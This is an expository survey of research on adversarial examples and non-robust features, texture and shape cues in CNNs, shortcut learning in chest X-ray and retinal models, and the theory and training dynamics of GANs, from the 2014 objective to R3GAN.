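In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the weights respond to real patterns in the images. Suppose y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the small change to each image that lowers y × f(x) the most.

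If a feature is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1, its average agreement with the correct label falls from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is robust. Another feature might have an average agreement of 0.5, while an invisible change to the image can move it by 3. This feature helps classify ordinary images, but under attack its average falls to −2.5 and it favors the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it doesn't account for attackers.

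To find out whether such non-robust features exist in real photographs, the group built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Assign each training image a target category, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under one such rule, every deer gets the target "dog" and every dog gets the target "frog".
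3. Alter each image slightly until the network puts it in the target category, then change its label to match. To a person, the result is a picture of a deer labelled "dog".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with the right labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
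| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is more striking, although the score is lower. A network that learned only from what people can see would learn that things shaped like dogs are "frogs". It would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong, scoring below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Only the invisible change connected the training images to the right answers. The deer labelled "dog" had gained some pattern that the first network associated with dogs, and the new network learned it. Ordinary photographs of dogs must contain the same pattern, or it would not have helped on the test images.

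This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on photographs of the same things tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a change that fakes a pattern for one network fakes it for another. Ilyas's group trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

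The group then tried to remove the faint patterns. Using a network trained to resist attack, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output for it as for a target photograph. They gave the adjusted image the photograph's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on a set of such images had some resistance to attack, although its training included no adversarial examples.

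### Whether the patterns are real

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed to a flaw in the random-target experiment. The altered images might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a slight dog-like outline, and the new network might learn from those. To test this, Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features. When trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, well above chance, so visible features had leaked in. When trained on the fixed-rule images, it reached only 6.8%, below chance, so this objection does not undermine the fixed-rule result.

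Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these changes, the network trained on the mislabelled images got 2.5% of ordinary test images right. It gave 75.9% of them the label that the fixed rule assigned to the visible object, so it had learned from what people can see.

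Memorising wrong labels can also create such flaws. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. Zhang's group found that networks can memorise noise and still generalise, but memorising made this network vulnerable to small changes.

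The Ilyas group replied that it had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's examples fit its account of transfer because they neither transfer nor teach a new network anything. Both kinds therefore exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often each occurs in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They checked whether a change that fooled one network also shifted the answers of four others trained in the same way. Weak attacks on an ordinary network often exploited flaws peculiar to it, while stronger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data. Slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the images restored the correct labels for about 86% of the examples built to exploit such flaws, but for under 5% of those from a standard attack.

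A further objection is to calling non-robust features "real". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features help with tasks other than predicting labels, such as restoring noisy images, which is what a diffusion model learns to do. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features gave 65% of the accuracy of natural images when the network had trained on labels, but only 14% when it had trained as a diffusion model. Robust features gave 88% and 86% respectively. The group concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task.

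This weakens the idea that the networks have found some hidden essence of a dog. It does not invalidate the mislabelling experiment, because a pattern can predict labels on new photographs without helping to restore the photographs themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may simply respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter such a detail without changing the animal as a whole.

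### How robust classifiers are now

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set and regenerates them as the network changes. In the 2014 experiments, it cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86% or more. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81%.

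The problem remains more than a decade later. In the January 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. An ordinary network gets about 95% of unattacked images right, though the experiments were meant to compare training methods, not to set a record. A network trained in the ordinary way on a robust dataset like the one Ilyas's group had built got only 2.0% right under the same attack. Crawford's group found that such datasets still contain non-robust features, so the filtering had worked less well than it first appeared.

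Adversarial training protected against flaws peculiar to one network, but it failed once the attacker could make changes large enough to manipulate the patterns in the data. For CIFAR-10, that took about 32 of 255 steps. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this weakness is normal for convolutional networks. Some methods can certify that no change below a given size will alter an answer. Go programs also have weaknesses that opponents can exploit.

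### Texture or shape

Experiments without adversarial attacks also show that networks and people use different patterns. The usual account, in which layers detect edges, then parts, then objects, implies that a network recognises a cat by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture disagree. They used a technique called style transfer to make an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

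The full test had 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another convolutional network.

The networks learned their preference for texture, apparently because it was an easy way to classify the original ImageNet photographs. Geirhos's group repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. When trained on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion. A network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels included the right ImageNet category in its top five guesses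 70% of the time, but this fell to 10% when it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

The evidence has weakened for the standard claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. In the images used to test for this bias, texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the textured background with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose with the amount of texture in the picture.

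Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline, and that people had answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. They replaced the forced choice with a test that weakens one kind of information at a time and measures the remaining accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping strong edges.

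| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert's group concluded that ordinary convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. The comparison with texture is uneven because, by the group's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The group acknowledges that neither method removes its target completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

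Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that people often disagreed about which texture the original images showed. The scoring doesn't show whether a network recognises much at all, since 8% right on shape and 2% on texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Kim's group made new images, each showing a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored networks on where they ranked the right category among all possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new test, almost exactly balanced, against 0.77 on the old one. Researchers still use the old test, though often with others. *The Shape of Events* (2026) combines it with tests that use shuffled tiles and pictures stripped of colour and texture.

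The broad claim of a built-in texture bias therefore no longer holds. Networks with basic training still depend much more than people do on small-scale detail, though, and the training data strongly affect which detail they use. Burgert's group found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and that those trained on aerial and satellite images relied most on texture.

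### Hospitals, markers and pneumonia

Medical images contain many patterns unrelated to disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examines how these patterns affect convolutional networks, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

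The measure of performance was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

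The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed it, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only about 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai.

The network scored 0.931 on the mixture, but when the researchers tested the two hospitals separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. Knowing the hospital does not help the network distinguish between patients from the same hospital.

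Zech's group then controlled the imbalance. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping pneumonia at 5% overall but varying its rate at each hospital. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network performed better on new patients from those hospitals than when the rates were equal, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain, with a range of 0.745 to 0.885 for the main result. The controlled experiment is still strong evidence that the network used the difference between hospitals.

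COVID-19 detectors were an even more extreme case. Many groups trained them on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

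DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the picture and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The group then trained GANs to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and the reverse. The GANs changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors assigned the transformed images to the opposite class.

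The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Using simpler networks did not help avoid the problem, and neither did training on a more careful dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

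Performance can also drop on other data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on two datasets collected at a single institution over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the dataset used to develop it and 0.67 on the other.

### Signals doctors had not known about

The same ability to detect unnoticed patterns can lead to a discovery. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, smoking status with an AUC of 0.71, age to within 3.26 years, and systolic blood pressure to within about 11 points. Doctors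 had not thought that these photographs contained such information, or at least not in a form they could measure.

Poplin's group also examined which parts of the eye the networks had used, and found that these varied with the prediction. They included the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Knowing that a network used the optic disc narrows the search for an explanation, but a doctor still would not know whether the disc's size, colour or shape differs between men and women.

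*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reviews later studies that tested candidate signals more directly. One group extracted the blood vessels from each photograph and gave a network only those. Its predictions of high blood pressure improved, so the vessels carry some of the signal, but the AUC was only 0.65. Another group studied how a patient's age and sex affect the prediction of other risk factors. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age from the eye can make a fair guess at blood pressure without detecting any direct effect of blood pressure on the eye.

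Predictions of race are harder to interpret. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could recognise patients' recorded race from medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* lists chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms among the images that allow accurate predictions. It calls such results surprising, partly because racial categories are imprecise.

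That study looked for the source of a similar signal in heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, which makes sense because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in known ways. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data, and inferring race from those. X-rays and ultrasound scans record different things, so this finding does not settle what the X-ray networks use.

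### When a good score could mean either

The pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 and the retinal network's 0.97 both came from tests on patients who were not in the training data. No one could tell from these scores alone that the pneumonia network relied partly on which hospital took the image, while the retinal network had found something new about the eye.

Researchers usually check for shortcuts by testing a detector on data from another hospital, and this did reveal them in the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can also work at the new hospital. Their detectors used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the original training data and the Spanish data. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs. The researchers concluded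 that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

A stricter test changes one suspected cause and nothing else, as swapping the markers did. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* does something similar with labels. It counts patients with other kinds of pneumonia as positive in one version of its test set, to check whether a detector responds to COVID-19 in particular or to pneumonia in general. These tests work only for causes that someone has thought of. A pattern that no one can name is difficult to edit out of a picture, so a doctor would have difficulty testing a possible discovery this way.

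Even a pattern that researchers have identified can be a discovery in one task and a shortcut in another. DeGrave's group found that networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and can still do so on X-rays from other hospitals. If the task is to determine sex, the network is using the right information. But if men in the data have COVID-19 more often than women, a COVID-19 detector can use sex to improve its accuracy, and this will keep working at every hospital with the same imbalance. The detector would rate a healthy man as more likely to be infected than a healthy woman, even if their lungs looked the same.

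## From 2014: why GAN theory does not describe GAN training

A classifier can be scored against correct answers, though the score can mislead. Generated images have no correct answers, so a generator's only measure of progress is the discriminator, which changes throughout training. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training the two networks together would end with the generator imitating its data perfectly. GANs have since produced good images without meeting those conditions.

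The first GAN worked on the first try, according to MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018). Goodfellow was out drinking in Montreal when friends asked for help with a program that would create photographs. They planned an elaborate statistical analysis of what makes up a photograph. Goodfellow told them it wouldn't work and thought of setting two networks against each other instead. He went home and wrote the code that night.

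### What the two networks optimise

In the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks a single score, V. The discriminator D tries to raise it and the generator G tries to lower it:

V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. V is high when D is close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for generated ones.

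The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Take one image, and write p for how often it occurs among real images and q for how often the generator makes it. Its contribution to V is

p log D + q log(1 − D)

The slope of this with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = p / (p + q)

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real.

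Putting this D back into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is the mean of two quantities, the average of log(p/m) over real images and the average of log(q/m) over generated ones, where m is the equal mixture (p + q)/2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. A generator that minimises V against a perfect discriminator therefore has to copy the real distribution exactly.

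Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes only cats. The best discriminator gives every dog a probability of 1 of being real and every cat a probability of 0.5/1.5, or one third. V is then −0.95, well above its minimum of −1.39, so in theory the generator is penalized for leaving out the dogs.

The proof that training reaches the minimum assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each change to the generator, and that each change acts directly on q, as if the frequency of every image could be adjusted separately. In practice, training changes the generator's weights, and changing one weight can alter every image it makes. Goodfellow's group also took only one discriminator step per generator step in their experiments, because training the discriminator fully each time would have been far too slow and would have overfitted the data. They recommended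 neural networks because they performed well, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

### When the discriminator is too good

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* why training the discriminator for longer makes GAN training worse, although it is the obvious way to bring practice closer to the proof.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example. The real data are points on a vertical line, and the generator's points lie on a parallel line at distance θ. Unless θ is zero, the lines share no points, and a discriminator can separate them perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2, whether θ is 10 or 0.001, and it drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. Its gradient is therefore zero whenever the lines are apart, so gradient descent on this divergence cannot move the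 generator's line toward the data.

Much the same is true of images. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while a GAN's generator often starts from about 100 random ones. However the generator transforms these, its possible outputs form a thin sheet with at most as many dimensions as it has inputs. Real photographs also seem to lie close to a thin sheet, because most arrangements of pixels look like static. Two such sheets generally either miss each other or cross in a thinner region, as two sheets of paper cross along a line. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, and that its slope is zero at almost every real or generated image.

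They tested this on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked very good. In the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

Goodfellow's group had already run into a version of this problem. Early in training, the discriminator assigns poor fakes a probability D of being real that is close to zero, and log(1 − D) barely changes when the fakes change slightly. The group therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D instead. When D is 1%, this change makes the gradient passed back from the discriminator's output 99 times as large.

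The substitute became common, but the 2014 proof doesn't cover the route it takes. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what it does when the discriminator is at its best. Each step lowers

KL(q‖p) − 2 × JSD(p, q)

where KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over generated images. The second term has the wrong sign, because it rewards the generator for being different from the data. The first term punishes strange images much more than missing ones. A generator that makes only cats has a KL of log 2, or 0.69. If it made both animals in the right proportions but devoted 1% of its output to something that never occurs in the data, its KL would be infinite.

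This matches the convincing but too similar images that people saw in practice. It is only a partial explanation, because the derivation assumes that the two distributions overlap, and the same paper argues that they usually don't. When they don't, according to another of its theorems, small random errors in the discriminator can make the generator's updates vary wildly. That theorem assumes that errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope are unrelated, which Arjovsky and Bottou conceded was too strong. Still, in their experiments the updates grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the images got worse.

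### A better distance that the networks do not compute

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far apart two distributions are. If the generated points are a pile of earth and the real points are the shape it should have, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape the pile, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. For the parallel lines, this distance is θ. It falls steadily as the lines get closer, so the generator always has a slope to follow.

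Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is impractical for images, but there is an equivalent formula:

W = the largest possible value of (average of f over real images − average of f over generated images)

Here f can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. If the real data lie on the line x = 0 and the generator's output lies on x = 3, then f(x) = −x is 0 on the first line and −3 on the second, and the difference of 3 is the distance.

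In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the critic takes the role of f. To limit its slope, Arjovsky and colleagues kept all its weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. They updated the critic five times for each generator update. A better critic now gave the generator a more reliable gradient instead of a vanishing one. They reported steadier training, much less mode collapse, and a training curve that fell as the pictures improved. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) soon replaced the limit on the weights with a penalty on any slope that differs from 1, and this version, WGAN-GP, became the best known.

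Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether the critic computes the new distance, which had seemed a natural explanation for the better results. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. Then they trained a WGAN-GP critic on the same two sets for 300,000 updates. After they corrected for the critic's actual slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true value. Estimating the distance is harder in real training, because the generator usually changes after ten critic updates or fewer.

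The group also trained a GAN on photographs of faces with a different method, which estimates the distance between small batches of images very accurately. The faces came out blurry. WGAN-GP estimated the distance badly but produced realistic faces, and its training loss did not fall as the faces improved.

Part of the reason is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a sharp photograph of one face can be far from a sharp photograph of another, while a blurred average is moderately close to both. In one test, a batch of blurred averages was closer to the data than a batch of real photographs was. Small batches also give poor estimates of the distance. Stanczuk's group drew pairs of samples from a single 20-dimensional bell curve, so the true distance was zero. They calculated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. Researchers have estimated that CIFAR-10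 and a standard collection of faces also have roughly 20 dimensions.

So the original explanation is wrong, at least for WGAN-GP. Stanczuk and colleagues think the benefit came from limiting the critic's slope, which seems to help regardless of which distance the objective is meant to represent. They also cite a large comparison in which ordinary GANs did about as well once researchers had tuned their settings. There is less direct evidence for the slope explanation than against the original one.

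### Two numbers that never settle

All the arguments so far assume that the discriminator is fully trained before each generator update. In practice, the two networks train together, and this alone can prevent them from converging. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with a two-weight GAN they named the Dirac-GAN.

The real data consist of one number, 0. The generator always outputs θ, its only weight. The discriminator multiplies its input by ψ, its only weight, and in this example a high result means "generated". In the simplest version of the objective, which is linear like that of a Wasserstein GAN, the score is ψθ. The discriminator tries to raise it and the generator to lower it. The slope of ψθ is ψ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to ψ, so with a step size of h the updates are

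new θ = θ − hψ

new ψ = ψ + hθ

The only place where neither weight moves is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator is right and the discriminator has no preference. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives the square of the new distance from that point:

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 this factor is only 1.005, but over 100 steps it compounds to 1.64. Training spirals away from the solution wherever it starts.

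If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, the generator reaches the right answer after about 16 steps. By then ψ is close to its largest value so far, so it pushes θ past the answer. The discriminator's slope then reverses, and θ overshoots in the opposite direction. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but does not reverse it. With infinitely small steps, the path is a perfect circle. When Mescheder's group updated the two weights in turn instead of together, they found stable loops around the solution.

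The cure is to penalise the discriminator for having a slope. In the Dirac-GAN this means subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from its objective, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator's update becomes

new ψ = ψ + h(θ − γψ)

The extra term pulls ψ towards zero and works like friction on a swinging pendulum. The table shows the distance from the solution when h = 0.1 and training starts at θ = 1, ψ = 0.

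| Steps | No penalty | Penalty with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.008 |

The same trouble can arise in a full-sized GAN when the real images lie on a thin sheet. Even if the generator's images are perfect, the ordinary objective doesn't stop the discriminator from sloping steeply away from the sheet, and that slope pushes the generator off it. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties, now known as R₁ and R₂. R₁ is the average squared slope of the discriminator at real images, and R₂ is the average at generated images. They proved that with either penalty and small enough steps, training converges if it starts close enough to a solution.

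The theorem applies only when the weights are already "close enough", and it doesn't explain how a network with random weights gets there. It also assumes that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. In practice, the penalty worked well from random starting weights. On photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on celebrity faces at 1024×1024 pixels, unpenalised training quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R₁ remained stable.

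The Dirac-GAN is less reliable for predicting which methods will fail. Wasserstein GANs and WGAN-GP don't converge in it when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, yet WGAN-GP produces good images. Mescheder's group left this discrepancy for others to explain.

### How many faces a generator knows

Even a GAN whose training settles may have learned only part of the data. The 2014 paper warned of a "Helvetica scenario", now called mode collapse, in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same image. This can start because the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator would be to make only the image with the highest score.

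A perfect discriminator would detect that a generator's images lack variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that a discriminator of limited size may miss this. Against a discriminator with n weights, a generator can bring the objective to within ε of its best value while producing only about n log n / ε² different images.

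The reasoning resembles the classical bound on generalisation. Suppose the generator only replays 50,000 randomly chosen real photographs. For any discriminator fixed in advance, the average output on those photographs is almost certainly close to the average on all real photographs. By the arithmetic used earlier for classifiers, there is a 95% chance that none of a million such discriminators has an average on the replayed photographs more than 1.3 percentage points below its average on all real ones. A network with more weights amounts to a longer list of discriminators, and fooling all of them takes more images. But the number of images needed grows only a little faster than the number of weights, whereas the variety of possible faces is practically unlimited.

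Limiting the discriminator can help a GAN generalize. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proved that results on the training sample carry over to the full distribution if the set of possible discriminators is small enough, however large the generator. But if the set is too small, it cannot tell some distributions apart. The paper concludes that several GANs in use already strike the right balance. This is compatible with the result of Arora and colleagues, because being able to tell two distributions apart in principle only guarantees that their measured difference isn't zero, and that difference can still be too small to correct the generator.

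The theorem shows that such generators can exist, but it does not show that training finds them. To find out, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, needed to count how many different images a generator can make. They used the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over half, although there are 365 days to choose from. In general, if a generator has N equally likely images, a sample of s contains a duplicate with a probability of about

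1 − e^(−s²/2N)

Duplicates therefore become likely once s is near the square root of N. Arora and Zhang drew a sample of images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed the same picture. They then repeated this with new samples.

They trained DCGAN on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A sample of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. From this they estimated that the generator could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. The formula gives about 115,000 if all are equally likely. The closest training photographs showed different faces, so the generator hadn't memorised its training data. Another design, ALI or BiGAN, needed samples of 1,000 for duplicates to be as common, which suggests up to a million distinct faces. That is about five times the number of training photographs,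 but still few compared with the variety of real faces.

Variety differed a good deal between subjects. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 was likely to produce a duplicate in a sample of only 50 cars, but for aeroplanes the sample had to reach 500. By the same rule, this generator could draw only about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes, leaving everything else unchanged. The number of distinct faces rose roughly in line with the discriminator's size before levelling off, which is consistent with the theorem. They called this a crude first test, and it does not rule out other reasons why a larger discriminator might help.

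The birthday test can underestimate a generator's variety. A generator that made one face 10% of the time and never repeated any other would appear to produce very few distinct faces, although repeating one face that often would also be a serious fault. The test also needs sharp pictures. On bedrooms, the results were inconclusive, and the most similar pairs were mostly spoiled images with the same pattern of noise, which made up about 5% of the output. For faces, any errors in the similarity measure would make the estimated number of distinct faces too high, because a better measure could only find more duplicates.

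### A modern GAN without the tricks

By the early 2020s, a good GAN depended on many tricks that researchers had found by trial and error. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, removed most of them. They started from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN from Nvidia, and ended with a simpler network called R3GAN.

R3GAN changes the objective in two ways. Its discriminator compares images in pairs, one real and one generated, and learns to give the real one the higher score, while the generator learns to reverse the order. This is meant to prevent mode collapse, since generated images are compared with real images of every kind. R3GAN also uses both of Mescheder's penalties, R₁ and R₂, for stability. This objective let the group drop StyleGAN2's special features and use a plain, modern convolutional design. They proved that training converges when it starts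 near a solution, the same kind of guarantee that Mescheder's group had given.

They tested variety on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With both penalties, the paired objective produced all 1,000 and the original GAN objective produced 693. With R₁ alone, training failed with both objectives.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A classifier trained on ImageNet turns real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the averages and correlations of those features. A lower FID is better. On faces at 256×256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. R3GAN scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, generating each image in a single step.

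These results are good evidence that many of the old tricks were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that R3GAN has learned the full variety of faces. A program that only replayed 50,000 photographs from the dataset would have a nearly perfect FID, for the same reason that it would get past the discriminators in Arora's argument.

### What the proofs of 2026 cover

Recent theory either describes simplified GANs exactly or describes real ones only partially. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs*, analyze the whole course of training instead of only its end. In their model, each data point is a combination of a few hidden directions plus noise, and the generator has to find those directions. As the number of dimensions grows, the randomness of individual training steps averages out, and a small set of equations predicts how closely the generator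 matches the data throughout training.

In the equations, training succeeds within a range set by the noise and the learning rates of the two networks. Learning never starts if the strongest pattern in the data is too weak, and the correct solution becomes unstable if any pattern is too strong. Several weak patterns that tend to occur together can combine into one strong enough to learn. Simulations matched these predictions.

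This precision requires a very simple GAN. The generator is linear, so it can only add up fixed patterns in varying amounts, and it has no layers of filters. The discriminator measures squared projections, so its average output depends only on the strengths of the patterns and the correlations between them. It could not tell photographs of faces from random noise with the same correlations. Bond and Doğan also used this linear generator in their experiments on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10.

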